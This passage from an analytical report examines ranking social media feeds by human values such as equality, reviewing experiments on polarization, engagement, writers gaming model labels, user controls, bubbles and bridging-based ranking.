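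Recognisability is also a poor target for designers. The easiest feed to recognise as "equality" might be 20 posts that contain the word, including some that mock the idea. A subtler feed would be harder to recognise but might be better to read. People can also recognise a feed without liking it, and the experiments didn't test whether they would rather read the value-ranked feed than X's.

Kolluri and colleagues ran a similar test for Alexandria, but with language models instead of people as judges. Given the weights and two feeds, three models picked the value-ranked feed 71.3 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4o scored 76.0 per cent, but it may interpret posts in the same way as GPT-4o-mini, which comes from the same company and produced the labels. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a user would notice the difference.

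### Which values X's order favours

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also used their labels to measure the values in X's own order. For each value, they calculated

strength = Σ label_i / log₂(i + 1),

where i is a post's position in the feed. A label counts fully for the first post, half for the third and a third for the seventh, because people pay more attention to the top. For a feed of 20 posts, the maximum is about 42.

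Pleasure was the strongest value, at 8.86, followed by novelty at 7.13. Values that Schwartz classes as personal averaged 4.14, compared with 1.55 for those he classes as social. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that engagement feeds prioritise the individual. Bernstein and colleagues had already argued this from the signals used in ranking.

The figures describe what the feeds contain but don't show that engagement ranking is the cause. People may write more entertaining or novel posts than posts about equality, in which case a newest-first feed would show a similar pattern. Comparing the two kinds of feed for the same users would settle this. The figure for novelty is also less certain than most, because GPT-4o did worse than a single person at labelling it.

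The 47 people with all 19 sliders changed their feeds considerably. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the original and re-ranked feeds using Kendall's τ, which is the share of post pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. The average was 0.06, so about 53 per cent of pairs kept their order and 47 per cent were reversed. They infer that current algorithms don't reflect the values that users want to see. But a random order would also give a τ of about 0, so the result shows only that the feeds were different.

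The changes by value group are more informative. On the same scale of about 42, average strength rose by 4.47 for self-transcendence, which includes caring and equality, and by 3.83 for openness to change. It rose by only 1.31 for conservation and 1.27 for self-enhancement. Users thus got more posts about the welfare of others. But openness to change includes novelty and pleasure, so there is little sign that users were trying to avoid what X already gave them.

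### What people ask for and what they click on

Sliders record stated preferences, or what people say they want, while clicks show what they choose in the moment. The two can conflict even over a single post. Meta says that some Facebook users like a post and then tell the company they want to see fewer like it. One person interviewed by Kolluri and colleagues tried to read only posts from accounts they followed, but often drifted to the "For You" feed and lost time there.

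The sliders don't necessarily show people's real wishes any better than their clicks do. Knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, which were popular in the experiment with Alexandria, are flattering things to ask for when researchers are watching. In everyday use, some of the same people might scroll past an informative post and stop at a joke.

People also learn what they want by seeing the results, as the interviewee whose feed filled up with politics did. That person's second set of weights probably reflected their wishes better than the first. A designer could therefore ask people to review their weights after a week, or add a button for marking posts that fit their values, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest.

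The best test would give people both feeds for several weeks and record which one they keep using and which one they are glad to have used. Kolluri and colleagues ask whether users would go back to engagement ranking, but their experiment was too short to find out. The second experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also took place in a single session.

Over time, the two kinds of preference could start to affect each other. If a user upranks caring and then likes the posts that appear, X's algorithm may gradually learn to include more posts like them in the inventory. If the user ignores those posts, X may include fewer and fewer, leaving fewer for the slider to move up.

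### Controls that platforms offer

Facebook has let users state some preferences for years. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced buttons for requesting more or fewer posts like the one shown, now called "Interested" and "Not interested". The buttons don't record the user's reason, so the platform has to infer it. A person who rejects an angry post about tax may dislike the anger, the subject or the author. One of Alexandria's interviewees complained that the effects of "Not interested" buttons don't last.

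Users can give more detail through Meta's newer control, Your Algorithm. Сизов (2026) reports in *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* that it started with Instagram's Reels in December 2025, reached the rest of Instagram's recommendations in June 2026 and came to Facebook that October. Facebook may also ask people what they liked or disliked about a post, which could help to show whether they were reacting to its anger or to the subject of tax.

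*Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a list of interests that Facebook generates from a person's activity. The user can add or remove topics, or type a request. Social Media Today reports that tapping an interest on Reels brings up examples of the videos it covers. Alexandria could likewise show a few example posts for each value, which would explain its slider better than a one-line definition.

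The prompt works on interests too, so a request for "more posts that treat people as equals" might bring in posts that attack equality. A new interest gets extra weight only for a limited period, but a weight in Alexandria stays until the user changes it.

*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a control that covers both values and topics. MySky runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds, and has more than 60,000 daily users. Renée DiResta built it with Jonathan Stray, the lead author of one of Alexandria's six frameworks.

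MySky has sliders for each stage of the ranking:

- The source sliders determine where posts come from. In one published example, 30 per cent come from accounts the user follows, 20 per cent from posts those accounts liked, 25 per cent from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25 per cent from popular posts.
- The ranking sliders are called "Engaging", "Constructive" and "Politics". "Engaging" is a prediction of likes, shares and comments, "Constructive" is a quality or value of the post, and "Politics" is a topic.
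- Two further settings penalise repeated authors and repeated topics.

The source sliders give MySky's users some control over the inventory, which neither research system can offer. Raising one source also lowers the others, so users can see what they are giving up, whereas the 19 Schwartz sliders let people raise every value at once. But MySky treats "constructive" as a single quality, so someone who wants more equality and less tradition can't ask for it.

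Other controls are simpler or leave more of the work to the user. Kolluri and colleagues noted in 2025 that X lets people mute posts containing certain words. X also lets them switch to a newest-first feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention Skyfeed and Graze, two tools for building custom feeds on Bluesky.

| Control | What users can change | Values or topics |
|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm (Meta) | A list of interests, requests in plain language | Topics |
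| MySky (Bluesky) | Sources, engagement, constructiveness, politics, variety | Both |
| Muted words (X) | Words to hide | Neither, only wording |
| Custom feeds (Bluesky) | Which feed to follow, or how to build one | Depends on the feed |

Requests in plain language could eventually replace long lists of sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues see them as a promising way to express combinations of values, but they leave open whether people should write a request themselves or answer a series of questions. Answering questions would suit someone who types "more equality", because the software could ask whether they mean equal pay, equal treatment or something else. But it would take longer, and the wording of the questions could influence the answers, much as Alexandria's first five values seem to have done.

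A designer could test a feed that takes typed requests the same way as one with sliders. After typing a request, the user would see two unlabelled feeds, one following that request and one following a different one, and try to pick their own. If they can't, the text box may make them feel in control without giving them much control.

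## What ranking by a value does to readers and writers

A designer who upranks equality may want more posts expressing equality in the feed, readers who care more about equality, or a more equal society.

The experiments on Alexandria and the Schwartz-based system tested only whether ranking by values changes the feed. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people set their own weights, the average labels for caring, equality and related values rose, and people could usually pick out a feed ranked by equality. Neither research team measured whether anyone came to care more about a value after reading such a feed. This hardly matters for humour, because someone who upranks it probably just wants to laugh, but a platform that upranks equality for everybody presumably wants readers to care more about it.

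Letting users choose the weights also limits how much a feed can change their values, since most people who uprank equality probably care about it already. An experiment that randomly assigns individuals to different feeds can't show whether society has become more equal, because the groups being compared live in the same society.

Researchers have studied effects on readers most thoroughly for support for democracy.

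### Support for democracy as a label

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) started with eight attitudes that political scientists had measured in a study of 32,059 people. These attitudes include dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence, distrust of people in general, and support for undemocratic practices such as rejecting the result of a lost election. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on how much each post would promote each attitude in readers. A post's score was the sum of its eight ratings, from 8 to 24. The two raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895.

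In their first study, 1,380 Democrats and Republicans read one of six 60-post feeds on a mock website or no feed. Those with a feed spent about seven minutes on it. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale of about 100 points, and the researchers reversed the ratings to measure animosity.

| Feed | Animosity compared with the engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −4.97 |
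| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.48 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.21 (not significant) |
| Newest first | −4.82 |
| Balanced between left and right | −0.95 (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.07 |

Downranking anti-democratic posts reduced animosity, but showing posts newest first reduced it almost as much without any labels. The study therefore supports dropping engagement ranking more strongly than it supports using the label. The warnings, which blurred a post until the reader clicked on it, also made people more worried about freedom of speech, but the other two uses of the label didn't.

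This study's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues planned to use a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers make many comparisons. But the published p-values for downranking (0.02) and replacement (0.04) match what the averages and standard errors give without a correction. Neither result would remain significant after a correction for all 21 comparisons in the table.

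None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices, the outcome closest to what the label is meant to describe. Jia and colleagues note that earlier research had also found this attitude harder to change than animosity.

In the second study, GPT-4 rated 200 of the posts using the researchers' coding rules. Its total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with theirs. Agreement on individual attitudes varied widely, from an alpha of 0.81 for partisan animosity to about zero for support for undemocratic practices, so total scores can agree well even when the ratings for one attitude are unreliable.

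The rules may explain part of this. Under the rule for undemocratic practices, a post that supports no such practice still gets a 2 if it contains partisan name-calling or exaggeration. The rule for partisan violence works the same way, and the one for animosity is based only on these two features. An insult therefore raises at least three of the eight ratings, so the total probably measures hostility more than opposition to democracy. That would fit the results, since the feeds changed how people felt about the other party but not what they thought of undemocratic practices.

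The third study repeated the experiment with 558 people, using GPT-4's ratings. Compared with engagement ranking, downranking again reduced animosity by a quarter of a standard deviation. This makes it much less likely that the first result was a fluke.

### A week of reranked feeds on X

A mock feed full of political posts is unlike most people's real feeds, so Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used the eight attitudes to rerank real feeds on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

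The experiment ran during the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. They used a browser extension for ten days, the first three of which served as a baseline. A language model checked each political post for the eight attitudes, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw during the baseline.

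There were two separate experiments, each with its own control group:

- For 727 people, the extension either pushed hostile posts far down the feed or left the feed alone. The treated group saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group.
- For 529 people, it either added hostile posts from other participants' feeds or left the feed alone. The treated group saw 23 per cent more of them.

Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. But the two experiments support each other, because feelings warmed when exposure was reduced and cooled when it was increased.

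Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys in the feed, where people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. The survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions, so the relief was probably brief.

The participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. The final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so we don't know whether the warmer feelings lasted. The main outcome was how participants felt about the other party, which is very different from a commitment to fair elections.

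### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was longer and larger. Its organisers invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between groups, and a panel of academics judged the entries. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that either applied one of five rankers or kept the platform's own order. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025.

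The main outcome was affective polarization, which here means how much better people feel about their own party than about the other one.

| Ranker | What it does | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Upranks compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also downranks insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
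| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The combined effect is equivalent to 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues note that polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the rankers would reverse about two and a half years of that rise.

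They consider the result similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But that figure is the change in warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 points are the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other. Part of the gap closed because people cooled towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other must have risen by less than 1.5 points.

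The combined result passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, but the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankers had an effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one outcome would pass. The estimates for all five rankers showed a reduction in polarization, which is encouraging, but the researchers compared all five with the same control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted every estimate in the same direction.

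Of the five rankers, Uprank Bridging most resembles a value-ranked feed, because it averages labels for qualities such as compassion and sorts posts by the result. It moved posts by an average of about 30 per cent of the list's length, close to the 33 per cent expected from a random shuffle, but had no significant effect on polarization. The version that also downranked hostile posts did have a significant effect. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test downranking attacks on a value as well as upranking support for it. Neither Alexandria nor the Schwartz-based system can downrank attacks, because neither has a label for posts that oppose a value.

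The team found no significant effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about the other party's support for violence. News knowledge didn't improve either, even with Add News, the one ranker designed to improve it. Add News put more news in the feed and reduced polarization, but its readers were no better at telling real headlines from false ones.

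People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Their reported experience of the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covers meaningful connections, learning something useful, and seeing content that is upsetting or "bad for the world". The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of this decline. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that more news about the other side may simply be depressing, and adds that it had little chance to test the rankers on users beforehand.

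Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the team found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. The extension also didn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. In a lecture on the project, team member Budak (2026) also discussed the difficulties of constructing the outcome measures and relying on toxicity scores.

### When the feed changes and readers don't

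In a larger experiment, Meta and outside researchers reduced posts from untrustworthy sources in the feeds of more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), they saw about 70 per cent less of this content for three months. The researchers found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in the mainstream media or polarization.

One explanation is that most users already saw little misinformation. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by a misinformation researcher, reports this low exposure and warns that platforms may use the study to clear themselves of blame. Low exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because AdNews reports the same result among the people who had seen the most misinformation beforehand.

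Removing false posts may be worthwhile because people prefer true ones, but it won't necessarily make readers' beliefs more accurate. An "intelligence" ranking had more success in a 2026 experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. It made participants' factual judgements more accurate than either engagement ranking or a random order did.

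Changing a feed's ranking can also affect political opinions without affecting hostility. Timothy Graham, of Queensland University of Technology, describes an experiment in which some X users switched from the newest-first feed to the "For You" feed. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Yet according to Stray and colleagues, affective polarization didn't change. So a feed that expresses more equality might well change opinions about tax or welfare, but we can't learn whether it would from the experiments on hostility.

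The evidence so far on well-being is discouraging. Reranking seems to do little for mood, since it reduced anger on X only briefly and had no lasting effect in the Challenge. Hiding toxic posts may even do harm. In one six-week experiment, partly during the 2024 election campaign, people's mental health got worse when a browser extension hid such posts.

None of these experiments ranked feeds by freedom, equality or another broad value. To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign people to a feed that upranks equality or one that upranks an unrelated value, such as novelty. After several months, they would repeat Schwartz's questionnaire and ask about specific policies. They could also give participants some money and the chance to share it, to see whether any new enthusiasm for equality affected their behavior.

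Even if a feed clearly makes readers like their political opponents more, it might not make democracy safer. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization (dislike of the other side) weakens support for democratic norms or leads to political violence.

### Does ranking by values cost engagement?

Several experiments suggest that hostile posts keep people scrolling, which would give platforms a reason to resist these changes. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, which reduced the time people spent and the number of advertisements they saw. In an earlier draft, they reported that only 6.6 per cent of displayed content was toxic, so a fairly small part of the feed seems to matter commercially.

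The two versions of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues report different effects on engagement. The first reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. According to ScienceBlog, the *Science* version found that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. The revised finding deserves more weight, and it would worry a company that sells advertising by the view.

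Jia and colleagues found no reduction in time spent or satisfaction in their first study. Democrats were more satisfied with the downranked feed than with the engagement-ranked one. But the survey asked participants to read 60 posts, so how long they stayed is weak evidence of whether they would have come back the next day.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge provides the strongest evidence that engagement need not fall, because it lasted six months and people used their own accounts. On average, the five rankers reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The team doesn't know why X was different. If X's own ranking had already kept people on the site as long as possible, any change should have reduced their time. The increase suggests that X could make its feed less divisive without losing these users' attention, at least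 on computers.

The effect on engagement also depends on the method. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid posts, which leaves people with less to read, while most of the Challenge's rankers reordered, replaced or added posts. A platform that ranks by values would normally do the same, so its losses might be closer to the Challenge's few seconds. This is still a guess for equality or humour, since more jokes could easily increase engagement and earnest posts about equality could reduce it.

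### Writing for the label

In all these experiments, writers had no reason to write differently, because only a tiny share of their potential readers had a different feed. If a platform adopted value ranking, writers would soon notice which posts reached more people.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on feeds pays too little attention to how ranking changes what people post. People learn which messages the ranking spreads, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone, including readers whose own opinions the feed never altered. This would explain how experiments on readers can find small or mixed effects while the wider system still gets worse. The argument is about engagement ranking, but the same reasoning applies whatever the ranking rewards.

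In January 2018, Facebook began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations between friends and family. It had no direct measure of meaning, so it counted reactions, reshares and comments. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked internal documents that a substantial comment counted 30 times as much as a like. Posts that start arguments attract comments. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had responded by posting more attacks, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent.

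These are the parties' own accounts, and they had an interest in blaming Facebook for their tone. Still, the case shows how easily a measure can come to reward the opposite of the value it is named after. X gives writers a similar incentive because it weights replies especially heavily (Stanford University, 2026), and writers can get replies by infuriating people. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions in Epstein and colleagues' study of X, but replying was the interaction in which the posts people engaged with clearly diverged from their values.

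A value label depends on the text of a post, so it wouldn't reward an argument merely for attracting comments. But writers could exploit it by changing their wording. For example, someone could change "Join my trading course today", which expresses no equality, to "Everyone deserves an equal chance to get rich. Join my trading course today." The new sentence nearly repeats Alexandria's definition of equality, so the model might label the post 2 and rank it above a sincere post labelled 1.

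Labels may even be easier to exploit than engagement, because they come from a model and a writer can raise them without provoking real people to reply. If the platform used a public model, a writer could submit drafts to it until one got a 2.

Writers would also adapt to any flaw in a label. The Challenge team had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had used it to uprank nuance, people would have learned to write longer comments.

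Some adaptation by writers would be welcome. Stray and colleagues hope that journalists and politicians would write more constructively if constructive posts reached more people, which is one reason they expect larger effects on a real platform. This hope is most reasonable for labels that describe tone, because a politician who stops insulting opponents only to gain reach still makes the feed less insulting. It is less reasonable for equality and accuracy, because a post can use the right words without supporting equality or being accurate.

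What readers see in their feeds affects what they post themselves. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, the participants' own posts became less toxic. No one had rewarded them for this, so the effect doesn't depend on writers trying to rank higher.

When users choose their own weights, writers have less reason to tailor posts to a value label. If one reader upranks equality, another downranks it and a third cares only about humour, no single phrase gains reach with all three. The incentive is much stronger when a platform gives everyone the same weights, and stronger still if it publishes how it defines and weights each value, as critics of secret algorithms would like.

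A platform could test how writers respond to a new ranking by randomising communities instead of individual readers. Reddit, for example, could rank posts by a model's label for constructiveness in half of a large set of subreddits and keep the current ranking in the other half. Each subreddit has its own regular writers, who would have time to learn what the new ranking rewards. People who didn't know which subreddits had changed would then rate a sample of posts from before and after. If posts got higher labels from the model but the same ratings from people, the writers would have learned how to get higher labels without becoming more constructive.

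## Who chooses the values and what limits apply

When a platform applies the same weights to everyone, it changes what millions of people read and what writers try to write, while a user who adjusts a slider changes only their own feed. Individual users, communities, the platform, or a public process could set the weights. One example shows how these options differ. A user wants posts expressing equality at the bottom of the feed, as 13 of the 44 people with Alexandria's full library did. The slider doesn't record whether this user opposes equality, dislikes the way people on X argue about it, or just wants a rest from politics.

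### Four possible authorities

If each user decides, the software sets the weight to -1 without anyone else's approval. The posts stay online, and other people's feeds don't change. Central rules also suit many people badly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable posts entirely, while others wanted to see them so they could discuss them with friends and family who had read them. They also cite cases in which platforms mistook minority members' descriptions of racist abuse for hate speech. But if everything is left to users, their private choices add up. If most employers downranked equality, a disabled person's complaint about an inaccessible office would reach few of the people who could fix it, even though nobody meant to silence anyone.

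Kolluri and colleagues suggest that a community, such as a subreddit, could choose the weights for its own space. A chess forum might lower equality posts because they are off topic, while a forum for disabled people might raise them. The user in the example could join the first and avoid the second. Bernstein and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argued that marginalised groups lack equal access to general public debate and have to gather elsewhere to be heard. But communities have minorities too. If the men who run a programming forum bury posts about unequal pay, the women in it can escape the ranking only by leaving the forum and losing its advice.

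The platform can see the whole inventory and respond to harms that no single user would notice, such as a coordinated campaign of abuse. It could refuse to offer a negative weight for equality, or it could apply one to everybody. Applying one to everybody would please the user in the example but impose the same feed on people who wanted the reverse. Platforms already make decisions on this scale. Bernstein and colleagues observed in 2023 that TikTok wanted to be "the last happy corner of the internet", which can mean demoting politics. They ask whether one chief executive should have this much control over public discussion, and owning the software does not seem to qualify anyone for it.

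Bernstein and colleagues mention democratic participation combined with a bill of rights as a public process for choosing values. One model is the citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public discusses an issue with impartial facilitators (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023, *Bridging Systems*). Ireland has used assemblies on abortion law and France on climate policy. An assembly might decide that anyone may downrank equality in their own feed but that no platform may do it for all users. A bill of rights could stop a majority from burying a minority's posts. But X has users all over the world, so it isn't clear which public should decide. A public body that ranks speech by its values could also easily become an arm of the government.

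Who should choose the values depends on how many people the choice affects. Users should control their own feeds by default, because they feel most of the effects and can reverse the choice. A weight that applies to everyone needs a public justification, because people who disagree with it can't opt out. On this view, the user in the example gets the feed they asked for, unless feeds like it do serious harm.

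### Do value sliders create bubbles?

Kolluri and colleagues worry that users will uprank only the values that fit their ideology and so see a narrower range of posts. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People's values correlate with their politics.
2. People uprank the values they hold and downrank the ones they reject.
3. Ranking by those values removes posts from the other political side.
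4. Seeing fewer of these posts does harm, for instance by making people more hostile or less informed.

The first premise is well established as a tendency. Kolluri and colleagues cite research that associates Schwartz's conservation values with conservatives and associates universalism, which includes equality, with liberals. They didn't test the link among their own users.

The second is partly true. Slider weights had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's questionnaire answers, which leaves room for many exceptions. One participant interviewed by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues saw the sliders as a way out of a bubble. They wanted to see the other side's views but complained that X showed only the worst of them, and found that ranking by values could bring up opposing posts they still liked.

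The third premise doesn't follow from the first two, because posts from both sides can express the same value. Suppose an inventory has 50 political posts from the left and 50 from the right, and 15 of the left's posts and 5 of the right's express equality. Upranking equality puts those 20 posts first, so the top of the feed is 75 per cent left-wing. Downranking it puts the other 80 first, and 45 of those (56 per cent) are right-wing. In this example, downranking equality narrows a user's feed much less than upranking it.

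The political mix of a feed doesn't fully show whether it has narrowed. Since the Schwartz-based system gives attacks on equality a label of 0, downranking equality lowers the posts that defend it and leaves the attacks where they were. The user would then see one side of that argument. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that value-ranked feeds expressed every value more strongly on average than X's order did, but this doesn't rule out narrowing. An average over many people can rise for both tradition and independent thought even if each person sees more of only one.

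Evidence for the fourth premise is weak, at least for hostility. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no effect on polarization. In another experiment they cite, people subscribed to news outlets from the other side, and polarization fell by about 1 point on a 100-point scale. Ovadya and Thorburn point to research suggesting that indiscriminately showing people posts from the other side may make relations worse. These results are less relevant to knowledge, because someone who never sees posts about discrimination could remain friendly towards everyone and still vote on the subject in ignorance.

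Defenders of sliders reply that engagement ranking already narrows feeds without users' consent. Kolluri and colleagues add that it gives users no explicit controls for leaving the bubble. This is a good argument about consent, but whether engagement ranking narrows feeds is disputed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite a finding that people who use social media see more political news from the other side than people who don't, and Ovadya and Thorburn say that several studies have looked for algorithmic bubbles without finding them. If engagement-ranked feeds are fairly broad, defenders can't cite their narrowness to justify sliders that make feeds narrower. Both research systems also rerank posts that X has already selected, so any narrowing by the sliders adds to X's own. Researchers could measure the added narrowing by comparing the political mix of the same person's feed in X's order, in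 newest-first order and in the order their sliders produce.

### Bounds on a user's weights

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a limit in case bubbles prove harmful. Users could change how common a value is in their feed, but only within certain percentiles of the whole population. The researchers don't give details, but the platform could count how many of every 100 posts in each person's feed express equality. Suppose a tenth of people see fewer than 3 and a tenth see more than 20. With bounds at the 10th and 90th percentiles, the user in the example would still get at least 3 such posts in every 100.

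Capping the slider wouldn't achieve this, because the size of a single weight doesn't affect the order. The software would have to reserve places for equality posts, including some near the top.

Guaranteeing each of Alexandria's 78 values at least 3 posts in every 100 would require 234 places. One post can fill several of those places, but the minimums would still leave little room for the user's own choices. Somebody would have to decide which values deserve a minimum, which again raises the question of who should have that authority.

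An upper limit is harder to defend than a minimum. In the experiment with Alexandria, 3 of the 44 people with the full library upranked "salvation" and 14 downranked it. An upper limit based on what most people see could stop a devout user from filling their own feed with religious posts, just because their taste is unusual.

The minimum for equality also depends on which feeds the platform uses to calculate the percentiles. If it uses people's current feeds, the minimum falls as more people downrank equality. If it uses feeds in the original engagement order, engagement ranking determines what counts as a normal amount of equality.

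### Bridging-based ranking

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest bridging-based ranking, which ranks posts higher when people on opposite sides approve of them. Ovadya and Thorburn say the goal of bridging is to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides. They stress that this doesn't require agreement, because a reader can respect a post and still reject its conclusion.

The simplest method, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, scores each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. The numbers here are invented, and the two groups are the same size:

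| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tax the rich until incomes are equal" | 95% | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| "Every station should have a ramp" | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Kitten video | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The average puts the tax post above the post about ramps, and max-min agreement reverses them.

Community Notes, the system X uses to choose which user-written notes to show beneath misleading posts, doesn't need groups defined in advance. It predicts each rating as

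average rating + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software estimates all of these from past ratings. Suppose the average and the raters' generosity are both 0, and two raters have viewpoints of 1 and -1. A note with a quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5 has predicted ratings of 0.8 and -0.2. Another, with a quality of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.1, has predicted ratings of 0.6 and 0.4. The second note ranks higher because the system ranks by quality, which here means the approval that shared viewpoints don't explain. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its original name, reports survey evidence that this method was better than one without bridging at finding notes that people of different political affiliations considered helpful.

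Neither method requires a definition of equality. The software needs only people's reactions, so a designer can avoid the dispute over equal opportunity and equal outcomes, and the same method can work in many languages. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging can therefore work at scale without overt discretion by platforms or governments. The word "overt" is important, because several choices remain:

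- Someone has to decide which divides count. Ovadya and Thorburn contrast deep political divides with harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing.
- The method treats approval from both sides as a sign that a post is good. But people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a small minority, and then a post demanding equal rights for that minority gets a low score from both.
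- It assumes that the ratings are honest, although campaigners could create fake accounts on each side.

Bridging therefore favours demands for equality that already have wide support, which many successful campaigns for equal rights lacked at first. Ovadya and Thorburn discuss a related objection, that some divides shouldn't be bridged because one group rejects the other's human rights. They also accept that bridging may mostly promote bland material, as the kitten video shows.

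There is little evidence yet that bridging improves a whole feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the Diverse Approval ranker had no significant effect on polarization and reduced time spent on X. The ranker used a language model's guesses about what both parties would value, so the result doesn't show whether approval from real people would work better.

Bridging looks more promising as a supplement to a minimum than as a replacement for users' weights. If a platform reserves 3 of every 100 places for posts about equality, it could fill them with the ones that other users who downrank equality usually approve of. The user in the example would then be more likely to see the post about ramps than the slogan about taxing the rich.

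### Who controls the library

Users can choose only from the values on offer, so whoever maintains the library has power over every feed that uses it. Kolluri and colleagues describe two models from open-source software. In one, a steering committee checks each proposed value for accuracy and suitability. In the other, anyone can add a value that breaks no rules. The researchers leave open which model is better, who should moderate, and who should decide on mergers.

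A committee can reject careless definitions, like the one that counted complaints about spam as spam. It can also reject definitions for political reasons, perhaps without noticing that it is doing so. Letting anyone add definitions avoids this political filtering but makes misleading names more likely. An entry called "child safety" could have a definition that upranks attacks on one party's schools policy, and most users would read only the name.

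Changing an entry in the library can do more damage than adding one. Suppose the maintainers widen "equality" from equal opportunity to include equal incomes. A user who set it to -1 now loses posts about wages as well, without having touched the slider. Merging or removing values can also change a feed without warning. Maintainers should keep old versions, tell users about changes, and ask before moving their weights to a new definition.

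It is probably best to let anyone publish a value and have a committee control only a recommended list, with published accuracy tests for each entry. The committee would still have considerable power. Alexandria's first screen seems to have steered people towards the values it showed, so choosing what new users see first may matter more than choosing what the library contains.

### Misuse by an owner or a government

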